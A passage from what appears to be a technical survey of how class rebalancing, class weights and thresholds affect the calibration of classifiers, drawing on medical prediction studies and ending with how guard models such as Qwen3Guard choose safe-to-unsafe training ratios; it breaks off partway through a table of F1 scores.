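After full balancing, a score of 0.5 always corresponds to the original base rate, so a threshold of 0.5 now flags every message with a true probability above 1%. By the cost formula, a 1% threshold is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that balances its data and keeps the default threshold has accepted that ratio, perhaps without knowing it. If harm became ten times rarer and the team balanced its data again, the implied ratio would rise to 999, even though a miss would be no worse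 than before.

The formula also works backwards:

p = βp_s / (1 − p_s + βp_s)

On the log-odds scale, the change is the same for every message:

log-odds of p_s = log-odds of p + ln(1/β)

Although this shift is the same for every message, about 4.6 in the example, it widens the differences between low probabilities and nearly eliminates those between high ones. If a team stores its scores to two decimal places, every message with a true probability above about 0.67 has a score of 1.00, and the team can no longer use the inverse formula to distinguish these messages.

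Oversampling has the same effect in an ideal model, because 99 copies of each harmful message also multiply the odds by 99. So does class weighting. Among messages with a true probability p, the average weighted loss is

−w × p × log(s) − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

Setting its derivative to zero gives the score that minimises it:

s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p)

The model learns the true odds multiplied by w. With w = 1/β, the scores are identical to those after undersampling.

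In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested this prediction on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained neural networks with errors on pneumonia cases counting the same as other errors, 9 times as much, or 99 times as much. The scores were well calibrated with equal weights and became steadily less so as the weight rose, closely following the theoretical curve. Applying the inverse formula restored calibration. The final score for each X-ray was an average over 80 networks, which the researchers think probably helped, so a single network could fit the theory less well.

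### Moving the threshold instead

The shift doesn't change an ideal model's ranking, so lowering the threshold moves the decision boundary just as balancing the data does, without harming calibration. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scores flags the same messages as a threshold of 0.01 on the original ones. In real and simulated medical data, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that moving the threshold gave much the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as resampling.

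Elkan works out how to choose the class proportions if a team does want to keep a fixed threshold. To make a threshold of t₀ act like a threshold of t, the number of safe examples should be multiplied by

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1. With t₀ = 0.5, the team should keep one safe message in nine, which leaves 11,000 safe messages and 1,000 harmful ones. Equal classes would be wrong here because they would weight a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm.

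Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities. This also makes the system easier to run, because an operator can change the threshold without retraining.

For some models, class proportions affect little besides the scale of the scores. A Bayesian classifier models the content of each class separately, so resampling changes only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees choose nearly the same splits whatever the proportions, but the proportions do affect pruning, which removes branches that add little accuracy. When harm is rare, the widely used C4.5 algorithm often prunes the tree until it classifies everything as safe. Balancing the data would prevent this, but so would skipping the pruning, and Elkan cites experiments in which unpruned trees gave the best probability estimates.

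Saving computing time is a better reason to undersample. A platform with a billion safe messages doesn't need to train on all of them, as long as it corrects the scores afterwards.

### When real models depart from the formula

Undersampling discards information, including 98,000 of the 99,000 safe messages in the example. If one safe message in 1,000 is a chemistry homework question, undersampling cuts the number of these questions from 99 to about one, which leaves the classifier almost no examples from which to learn that they are safe. Oversampling and class weighting avoid this loss, but a model trained on each harmful message 99 times may memorise the messages instead of learning what they have in common.

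Despite the lost data, undersampling can sometimes improve the ranking. Two messages with true probabilities of 0.010 and 0.012 are hard to put in the right order, but after balancing they should score 0.50 and 0.55. The gap is 23 times as wide. If the smaller training set makes the model's errors grow by less than that, it will order the pair correctly more often. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues turn this into a general condition. With p for the true probability, undersampling helps when

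β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(error variance with undersampling / error variance without it)

With β = 1/99, the left side is about 25 at a true probability of 1%, falls to 1 at about 9%, and is 0.04 at 50%. Undersampling increases variance because it leaves less data, so it can't improve the order of messages whose true probability is above about 9%.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues checked the condition on simulated data in which 5% of the cases belonged to the rare class. With full balancing, the condition held for 89% of the test cases. Among those cases, the correlation between the model's ranking and the true ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.75. But most of the gain was among cases that clearly belonged to the common class. A moderation team gets little benefit from a better ordering of messages that are almost certainly safe, unless its threshold is very low.

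SMOTE departs from the formula in a different way, because it changes what the harmful examples look like as well as how many there are. Suppose most abusive accounts in a dataset are a few days old and send spam, but four are hijacked accounts that are several years old. Each hijacked account has only three others of its kind, so at least two of its five nearest abusive neighbours are spam accounts. SMOTE will place some synthetic abusive accounts between the two groups, at ages where nearly all the real accounts may be innocent. The odds of abuse rise by far more than a factor of 99 there, and by less at the outer edges of each group, where SMOTE adds few points. The ranking can therefore change too, and no single shift in log-odds will undo the effect.

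### Networks that ignore class weights

The argument for class weighting depends on the model having to trade off errors on harmful examples against errors on safe ones. A large neural network may avoid this tradeoff by fitting every training example almost perfectly. The loss on each example is then close to zero, even after it is multiplied by a weight of 99.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had vanished for most of the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of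 models that had the same class weights but different random starting points.

The researchers had expected this from theoretical work on simpler, linear models. When a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent, the usual training method, gradually settles on the line with the widest gap between them. That line depends only on where the nearest examples lie, so giving an example more weight does not move it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a mathematical theory of the fading in deep networks.

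Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in BERT, a language model that they trained to recognise sentences with the same meaning. But the most extreme weights stopped mattering only after more than 100 passes through the data, and developers typically train BERT for three or four. A guard model trained for a similarly short time will therefore probably still respond to class weights, though how strongly is hard to predict. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, both restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. The X-ray networks used batch normalisation and stopped training early, which may be why they followed the formula so well.

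When Byrd and Lipton cut the number of cats or dogs in the training set, the networks favoured the larger class. This effect lasted even when they weighted the loss to compensate. They suggest undersampling as a possible alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. They looked only at which class the networks chose, so their results don't show how the weights affected calibration.

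The inverse formula is also risky when the weight's effect fades during training. Suppose a team trains with w = 99, but the effect has worn off by the end. A message with a true probability of 0.05 then scores 0.05, and correcting that score for the weight would wrongly reduce it to about 0.0005.

### Correcting the scores after training

Recalibration means fitting a correction that turns scores back into probabilities. The simplest version, the prior correction, needs no labelled examples beyond those that establish the base rate. With π for the harmful share of the training data and π′ for the base rate in use, Elkan shows that

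new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For balanced training data and a base rate of 1%, this divides the odds by 99, and a score of 0.84 goes back to 0.05. π′ should come from a random sample of the stream. If a team calculates it from data after a filter has removed half the harmful messages, the corrected odds will be about half what they should be.

The prior correction assumes that the classifier was well calibrated on its own training data. When it wasn't, the correction carries the errors over. Platt scaling can repair some of them. The team takes a labelled sample with the same mix as real traffic and fits a logistic regression with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

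log-odds of harm = a + b × score

Platt scaling has become a popular repair after undersampling, though Platt designed it for models whose outputs can be any number, not just those between 0 and 1. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that it cannot fully correct a classifier that has learned its undersampled data perfectly, because the exact correction is a constant shift in log-odds, which a straight line in the raw score can't reproduce. Using the log-odds of the score as the input solves this and gives the same regression that measures the calibration slope. For the perfect classifier, the fit gives a = ln β and b = 1, which is the prior correction. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used a simpler version that fixes b at 1 and fits only a, so it can't correct scores that are too extreme.

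Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score can't mean a lower probability. It sorts the labelled cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has a smaller share of harmful cases. If 10% of the cases scoring around 0.6 are harmful but only 8% of an equal number around 0.7, both groups get 9%. The resulting correction is a step function, and each step needs enough harmful cases for a reliable estimate. A random sample of 10,000 messages contains only about 100 harmful ones if the base rate is 1%.

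To compare the methods, Phelps and colleagues simulated cases whose true probabilities they knew, averaging 2.1%. They made up the outputs of four classifiers trained on undersampled data: one accurate, one with scores too close to 0.5, one with scores too extreme, and one with random noise. They fitted the corrections on 100,000 cases and tested them on a million others. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the corrected probabilities, in percentage points:

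| Correction | Accurate | Too close to 0.5 | Too extreme | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | 0 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling, raw scores | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling, log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Smooth curve, log-odds | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The prior correction worked perfectly for the accurate classifier and very badly for the one with extreme scores. This matters for guard models because Liu and colleagues found that several of them give mostly extreme scores. Platt scaling on raw scores did best when the scores were too close to 0.5, but only because the researchers had given that classifier exactly the distortion the method assumes. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so it gave the same result for the first three classifiers.

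Phelps and colleagues recommend the smooth curve when a team doesn't know what kind of errors its classifier makes. But the curve needs plenty of rare cases. In another simulation, the average probability was 0.22%, so the 100,000 cases used for fitting included only about 220 from the rare class. With so few, the smooth curve did no better than Platt scaling on log-odds for any of the four classifiers.

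Common test measures can miss a poor correction. For the accurate classifier, the Brier score was 0.02025 after Platt scaling on raw scores and 0.02024 after Platt scaling on log-odds. Yet in the simulation with the rarest outcome, scaling the raw scores severely underestimated the probabilities for the highest-risk cases. In moderation, those would be the messages an operator most wants to block.

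A team should fit any of these corrections on examples that the classifier has not trained on, because a network that has memorised its training data gives those examples unrealistically extreme scores. None of the corrections can repair the ranking, so if a filter has made rough jokes score higher than veiled threats, they will still score higher after the correction.

The prior correction did not improve the average calibration of gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on five datasets with these models, which combine many small decision trees. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.090 to 0.096 after the correction, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes the failure to the way SMOTE distorts the rare class. That may be part of the reason, but the same type of model had an ECE of 0.082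 without any resampling, and the prior correction was not designed to remove that error.

On one of the five datasets, a set of census records, the correction more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. The scores had apparently shifted much less than the formula predicts, so the full correction overshot. The records contain many yes-or-no features coded as 0 or 1, which may explain the smaller shift. SMOTE can give these features values such as 0.37, which no real record has, so a decision tree can learn to tell the invented examples from the real ones. Whatever the cause, a team that uses SMOTE needs a labelled sample to measure how far its scores have moved.

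### Logit adjustment

Some classifiers choose between several categories, such as "safe", "insult" and "threat". Logit adjustment applies the idea of a moved threshold to all of them at once. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, take the raw number that the model gives each category, which they call a logit, and subtract a term based on how common the category is in training:

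adjusted logit = logit − τ × log(share of the category)

With τ = 1, this amounts to dividing each probability by its category's share of messages. Suppose 99% of messages are safe, 0.9% are insults and 0.1% are threats, and the model gives a message probabilities of 89%, 9% and 2%. Dividing gives 0.9, 10 and 20, so the classifier chooses "threat".

The goal here is a low, equally weighted average of the error rates in each category. With two categories, this is the same as setting the threshold at the base rate, so it has the same drawback as balancing the data, which is that how much a miss counts depends on how rare the harm is. A team that knows how serious each kind of error is can weight the errors by that instead.

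Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into the training loss, where it replaces class weights. The loss adds τ × log(share) to each logit during training, and the model makes its decisions without that term. This forces the model to leave a wider gap around rare categories, so the adjustment should still have an effect when the network fits its training data perfectly. With τ = 1, the team can add the term back afterwards to get ordinary probabilities.

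Logit adjustment after training depends on good probability estimates, which neural networks often don't provide. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest choosing τ by how well the scores are calibrated on held-out data. The method also assumes that the training examples of each category resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Thirty threats, for example, can't represent all the ways people threaten each other, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a category with very few examples can easily break this assumption.

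*Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes replacing the category's share of the training data with the average probability that the trained model gives that category. If class weights or other training choices have shifted the model by an unknown amount, this average should reflect the shift. The change raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points for all 12 image classifiers in the paper's main comparisons. The gains are small, and they don't establish that the probabilities became more reliable.

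### When the base rate changes

The share of harmful messages can change after training, for instance during a harassment campaign. If it rises from 1% to 3%, Elkan's formula multiplies the odds by about 3.1, and a message that scored 0.05 now has a 14% probability of being harmful. An operator with a cost-based threshold of 0.1 should now flag that message, either by correcting the scores or by lowering the threshold on the old scores to about 0.035. If the team tuned its threshold on old validation data, without reference to probabilities, it can't calculate the adjustment this way and would have to tune the threshold again.

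If nobody knows the new base rate, a team can estimate it from the scores. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a procedure that starts with the base rate from training, corrects the scores for it, and takes the average corrected score as a new estimate of the base rate. It then corrects the original scores with this estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. Latinne and colleagues (2001) had earlier used the procedure to label maps from remote sensing data and classified 5.8% more cases correctly.

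Suppose a classifier looks only at whether a message contains the word "bomb", which appears in half of harmful messages and 1% of safe ones. When the share of harmful messages rises from 1% to 3%, the average score rises only to 1.3%, because the classifier still calculates each score using the old rate. Recalculating the scores with 1.3% as the base rate raises the average to 1.6%, and repeating this step eventually brings the estimate to the correct 3%.

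The procedure works only if the proportions of harmful and safe messages have changed but the messages within each class look the same as before. If the base rate stayed at 1% but 2.5% of safe messages mentioned a bomb after news of an attack, the procedure would converge to an estimate of 4%. It would then raise the scores of safe messages about the news just as they became more common. Labelling a random sample of 2,000 recent messages would reveal the mistake, because a sample of that size estimates a base rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

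## Experiments on rebalancing in medicine and other tabular data

In theory, balancing the classes makes a model overestimate the rare outcome by a predictable amount and leaves its ranking almost unchanged. Most experiments that test this come from medicine, where doctors act on the estimated risk itself. The data are tables of patient records, so the results apply more directly to a classifier that scores accounts than to one that classifies messages.

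### Ovarian tumours

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths on it. They used data from 2,695 premenopausal women for training, of whom 518 had cancer, and from another 674 for testing. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE.

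The training data contained 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so balancing should add ln 4.2, or about 1.44, to the log-odds of every estimate and give a calibration intercept of about −1.44. The measured intercepts ranged from −1.32 with SMOTE to −1.50 with undersampling, each with a margin of error of about 0.2. Without balancing, the intercept was close to zero. ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every balancing method and without balancing.

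With a shift of this size, a woman with a true risk of 20% would get an estimate of about 51%. A clinic that meant to refer women for specialist surgery at a risk of 30% would refer them at a true risk of about 9%. At thresholds of 30% or higher, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so the clinic would have done better to refer nobody.

At the default threshold of 50%, the models trained on the original data caught only about 30% of the cancers. The balanced models caught around 70% and correctly cleared about three quarters of the benign tumours. The original models did about as well when their threshold was lowered to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data.

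Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 situations, with 2,000 training sets for each. They varied the number of patients, the number of predictors and the frequency of the outcome:

| Frequency of the outcome | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

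Balancing never raised the median ROC-AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. With 2,500 patients and an outcome frequency of 1%, undersampling leaves about 25 sick and 25 healthy people, which is very little data for a model with 24 predictors.

The simple formula doesn't cover all the errors in the simulations. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, also pushed the calibration slope below 1, so the scores were too extreme as well as too high.

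### More diseases and more flexible models

Most builders now use more flexible models than logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) ran a similar simulation with six learning methods, including random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost. They combined each method with no balancing or one of four kinds of balancing, and tested the resulting 30 models in 18 situations with 2,000 datasets each. The outcome affected 50%, 20% or 2% of patients. In every situation, the models trained without balancing were calibrated as well as or better than those trained with it.

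Studies of real patients mostly agree. *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling* (Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) examined models built from routine health records. The full version, published in 2024, covers 1,566 models and four databases. According to Intharah and colleagues, resampling generally did not raise ROC-AUC, and it led the models to overestimate risk. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* reports that logistic regression and tree-based models were very poorly calibrated after resampling, both in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial.

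*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful detail. The researchers collected ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain those models on balanced data, changing nothing else. The outcomes included diabetes, coronary artery disease and death in intensive care, and their frequency ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%.

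Random oversampling changed ROC-AUC by a median of −0.002 compared with training on the original data, undersampling by −0.004 and SMOTE by −0.01. The change for undersampling was not statistically significant. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method, which is a large increase for rare outcomes. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, an XGBoost model had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 both with and without undersampling, but undersampling raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.038.

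Andersen and colleagues also published the calibration intercept for each model, which makes it possible to check the log-odds formula against real data. Four examples show how the results differ between models:

| Outcome and model | Predicted by the formula | Undersampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
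| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula worked well for undersampling in all four cases. For logistic regression, it also worked for random oversampling and SMOTE. But the scores of the more flexible models sometimes shifted much less than expected after oversampling. These models probably learned to recognise the copied or invented patients individually, so the extra examples had little effect on new patients' scores. In the data on deaths, random oversampling also cut the calibration slope from 0.87 to 0.66, which would fit with memorisation.

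The prior correction would overcorrect that oversampled model, as Liu found with SMOTE on census records. If the model's error were only a constant shift of about 0.9, the corrected estimate for a patient with a 10% risk of dying would be about 1.3%.

Andersen and colleagues' figure of 9.6% for the outcome frequency in the data on weekly low blood sugar is probably wrong for the data that their XGBoost model used. Undersampling moved the model's intercept only to −1.02, although the formula gives −2.24 for a frequency of 9.6%. The original model was also well calibrated with a Brier score of 0.138, but a well-calibrated model can't score above π(1 − π), which is 0.087 at that frequency. A true frequency of about 27% would be consistent with both the intercept and the Brier score.

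The model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even before resampling. Its developers may already have used class weights, in which case the comparison shows the effect of balancing twice. The paper also reports a median PR-AUC drop of 0.1 for two of the methods, but its results for individual models imply a drop of about 0.01.

Undersampling clearly improved ranking in one case, raising the ROC-AUC of a random forest for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91. The dataset had 3.7 million measurements, so the model still had plenty of examples after undersampling. But PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking got worse near the top, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. A hospital that could respond to only a few alarms would have been better off with the original model.

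Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing. A milder ratio does less damage, but the damage may still be larger than expected. If 1% of cases belong to the rare class and a team raises this to 20%, the formula gives a shift of 3.2, compared with 4.6 for full balancing. A case with a true probability of 1% would still score 20%.

### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Liu is more optimistic about SMOTE than the medical researchers are. Across five public datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, SMOTE raised the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.052 to 0.061, while ROC-AUC improved from 0.850 to 0.867. Platt scaling on held-out data then cut the ECE to 0.021. These results suggest that using SMOTE and then recalibrating can give better-calibrated probabilities than doing neither.

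But the comparison favours SMOTE, because Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models. The fall from 0.052 to 0.021 shows that recalibration helps, but it isn't a reason to use SMOTE first. The improvement in ranking also disappeared after recalibration, when ROC-AUC was 0.848, slightly below the original 0.850. Part of this loss came from setting aside 30% of the training data to fit the recalibration.

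Four of the five datasets were also only mildly unbalanced, with at most 3.2 common cases for each rare one, so there was little room for a large shift. The fifth, a biological dataset called yeast_ml8, had 34 positive cases out of 2,417. SMOTE raised the ECE on this dataset from 0.008 to 0.019. The scores were then wrong by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which is a large error when only 1.4% of cases were positive.

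This dataset also produced Liu's worst result for undersampling, an ECE of 0.395. Liu attributes the result to the small training set, since undersampling left only about 50 examples. As evidence, Liu trained a model on another balanced sample of the same size and got almost the same ECE, 0.397.

That test can't separate the two explanations, because the second sample was balanced too. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would score every case 0.5, and its ECE here would be about 0.49, so the change in class proportions alone could account for nearly all of the error. Applying the prior correction to the undersampled model would have been a better test. If the ECE had stayed high, the lack of data would have been the more likely cause. One dataset with 34 positive cases is also weak evidence about how undersampling behaves when harm is rare but the dataset is large.

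Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration caused by rebalancing. This seems to contradict Liu, but Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, while Liu tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Changing the intercept can't fix scores that are too extreme. Suppose balancing has left two patients with scores of 0.98 and 0.50 when their true risks are 0.20 and 0.05. Their log-odds are 3.9 and 0, but should be −1.4 and −2.9. The first needs to fall by 5.3 and the second by 2.9, so no single shift corrects both. Platt scaling on the log-odds could correct both, because it can reduce the gap between them as well as shift them.

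One method that Carriero and colleagues tested is especially likely to produce such scores. It runs SMOTE and then deletes every example whose label differs from that of most of its three nearest neighbours. Removing these ambiguous cases makes the classes look easier to separate than they are.

The studies are therefore compatible. A team that has already balanced its data can usually correct most of the calibration error with a flexible method and enough held-out cases. Adjusting the intercept is enough when the model is simple and the training set is large. But no recalibration method can restore a ranking that resampling has damaged. For example, in the undiagnosed diabetes data, SMOTE cut the ROC-AUC of models built with AutoGluon, an automated model-building tool, from 0.84 to 0.73.

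### The case for oversampling

Some large experiments show that oversampling improves ranking. In 2019, Kovács compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, using four kinds of classifier. Intharah and colleagues report that, in his comparison, SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. Changing the classification threshold can't produce this improvement. Unlike most researchers who publish such comparisons, Kovács had no method of his own to defend.

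But the classifiers in that experiment were fairly weak. Kovács did not include random forests or gradient boosting, which are now the usual choice for tabular data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested both weak and strong classifiers in 2022 and concluded that balancing helped only the weak ones. In 2026, Sakho and colleagues compared ten rebalancing strategies on 13 datasets and found that training without rebalancing was competitive on most of them.

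Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark and reached the same conclusion. SMOTE did not differ significantly from no resampling in ROC-AUC with a random forest or gradient boosting. Ten other oversampling methods did no better than SMOTE, and class weights gave about the same results as SMOTE.

A builder who has to use a simple classifier, perhaps because it must run on very little compute, has a reason to try oversampling. Most others are likely to gain more by switching to a stronger classifier. The choice of oversampling method also mattered little in Kovács's experiment. For each classifier, the best of the 85 methods beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average ROC-AUC.

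There is less evidence for data with many features. Half of the datasets in the studies that Intharah and colleagues audited have nine features or fewer, whereas a text classifier may represent each message with hundreds of numbers. Blagus and Lusa found earlier that, on data with many features, SMOTE did little to correct most classifiers' bias towards the common class and was less effective than undersampling.

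### How the choice of measure decides the winner

In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers*, researchers predicted which people with diabetes would spend many days in hospital the following year. Models trained without oversampling had about the same ROC-AUC as those trained with random oversampling but labelled almost everyone as low-risk. The researchers judged these models not useful and left them out of further analyses, though they could have kept them and lowered the threshold for labelling someone high-risk.

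The study judged its models partly by sensitivity, another name for recall, and this measure rewards balancing almost automatically. So does the most popular measure in research on SMOTE, the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × share of safe cases correctly passed)

Suppose the scores of safe and harmful messages follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful. One model learns from the real mix and the other from balanced classes, both perfectly, and the operator keeps the threshold at 0.5:

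| | Real mix | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 97 | 841 |
| Safe messages flagged | 48 | about 15,700 |
| G-mean | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The balanced model has a far higher G-mean but a lower F1, because 19 out of 20 of its flags are false alarms. Both models have the same ROC-AUC. In this simple case, balancing the classes puts the model at exactly the threshold that maximizes the G-mean.

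The same pattern appears in real data. In their main benchmark, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six kinds of classifier on each, for a total of 636 comparisons:

| Measure | Comparisons that SMOTE won |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE also made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 comparisons (74%). Based on the same experiment, a researcher who reports only the G-mean would recommend SMOTE, while one who reports only PR-AUC would advise against it.

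The gain in G-mean isn't a good reason to use SMOTE either. For random forests and gradient boosting, Intharah and colleagues also tuned the threshold on the training data without resampling, and this beat SMOTE by a median of about 0.04 in G-mean.

Few studies of oversampling make this comparison. Intharah and colleagues audited 71 of them, published between 1997 and 2026, and found that 41 report the G-mean. Only three compare the new method with moving the threshold, and only one compares it with ordinary class weights. The share of studies that included a model without resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. None of the 71 reports any measure of calibration.

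This makes the research literature a poor guide for a builder who needs probabilities. Of the 69 studies in the audit that propose a new method, 68 conclude that it is the best overall. The exception is also the only one with a plan registered in advance. Its method performed no better than class weights, random oversampling or leaving the data unchanged.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

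Balancing can also change which cases a model flags, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Two models can make the same number of mistakes on different people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If a platform blocks someone's account, another model that did equally well on every test the platform ran might not have flagged it.

To measure how much models with similar performance disagree, researchers train many models, keep those that perform almost as well as the best one, and count how often each disagrees with it. Discrepancy is the highest share of cases on which any of these models disagrees with the best one, and obscurity is the average share. If four models disagree with the best one on 4%, 8%, 8% and 20% of cases, the discrepancy is 20% and the obscurity is 10%.

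In *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) used an automated tool to train sets of tree-based models on about 20 datasets. All four balancing methods they tried significantly increased both discrepancy and obscurity. Partial balancing did not help, but even the mildest version left only 1.25 common cases for each rare one, so a much smaller correction might still cause less disagreement.

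In a larger study, *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (2024), Cavus and Biecek tested ten balancing methods on 21 datasets, and all ten increased disagreement. With one variant of SMOTE, average discrepancy rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and average obscurity from 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the methods based on oversampling also improved ROC-AUC, with a median gain of about 0.1 for SMOTE. Strong classifiers gained far less in other studies, possibly because the tool used here spent little time tuning each model.

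Cavus and Biecek also tried to reduce the disagreement by removing features with no statistically significant relationship to the label. They recommend this, but their evidence for it is weak. Some of their plots support it. For example, filtering lowered discrepancy from about 0.5 to 0.3 after one kind of balancing. But their main statistical tests found no significant difference in discrepancy or obscurity between filtered and unfiltered data. When they took the balancing method into account, they found a difference in obscurity, but they describe it as an increase.

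Part of the rise in disagreement may come from the threshold. If every model flags 1% of accounts, two models can disagree on at most 2% of accounts. If balancing leads each model to flag 16%, they can disagree on up to 32%, even if their rankings are no less stable. Comparing the models at thresholds that flag the same share of accounts would show how much of the disagreement comes from balancing itself.

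## Safe-to-unsafe ratios in guard models

Guard models differ from the medical models in two ways that affect class proportions. They are language models fine-tuned on text, and their developers assemble the training data from many sources, so the data have no original safe-to-unsafe ratio to preserve.

A guard model that writes whichever of the words "unsafe" and "safe" is more likely has a threshold of 0.5. If its developers double the number of safe training examples and change nothing else, the odds of "unsafe" would in theory halve for every input. A message that scored 0.60 would then score 0.43 and be labeled safe.

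Doubling the safe examples shifts the log-odds by about 0.7, much less than the 4.6 shift between training data with equal classes and real traffic in which 1% of examples are unsafe.

Two practical reasons for this gap are that unsafe prompts are rare in real traffic and that well-trained chatbots seldom write unsafe answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built a set of 1.19 million examples for its guard models. Language models wrote many of the prompts from lists of keywords such as "TNT". To get unsafe answers, the team used base models, which have not yet had safety training. It also generated pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

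The examples within each class therefore differ from real traffic too. The prior correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, so it may not make a guard model's scores accurate.

### How Qwen3Guard used the ratio

In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples to one with twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones. The second set made the model more permissive, and it changed its label for some borderline test items from "unsafe" to "safe". The direction of this effect matches theory, but the team gives no figures for its size.

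The team then used the effect to create labels. It wanted a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on an operator's policy, but it had few such examples. It found more in four steps:

1. Split the training data into halves, A and B.
2. Train a strict model and a loose model on half A, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Run both models on half B, and label an example "controversial" if they disagree.
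4. Swap the halves and repeat.

According to the technical report, the strict model got extra safe examples in the second step and the loose model got extra unsafe ones. This contradicts the report's preliminary experiments, in which extra safe examples made the model looser. The report probably swaps the two descriptions by mistake. A team that copies the method should give the extra unsafe examples to the strict model and check on validation data that it flags more than the loose one.

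In theory, one model with two thresholds could produce the same labels. If the strict model trained on two unsafe examples per safe one and the loose model on two safe examples per unsafe one, they would disagree on exactly the messages that a balanced model scores between 1/3 and 2/3. In practice, two separately trained models also disagree by chance, so some "controversial" labels will be noise.

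The label also shows where models are uncertain, which may not be where people disagree. A veiled threat that both models confidently miss won't be labelled "controversial", even if human annotators would disagree about it.

### What the tolerance setting is worth

The finished Qwen3Guard model chooses between "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". In strict mode, the operator treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. These are the F1 scores of the model with 4 billion parameters on five sets of English prompts. The harmful shares come from the versions of the test sets that Liu and colleagues used in their calibration study:

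| Test set | Harmful share | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 69.5 | 82.8 |
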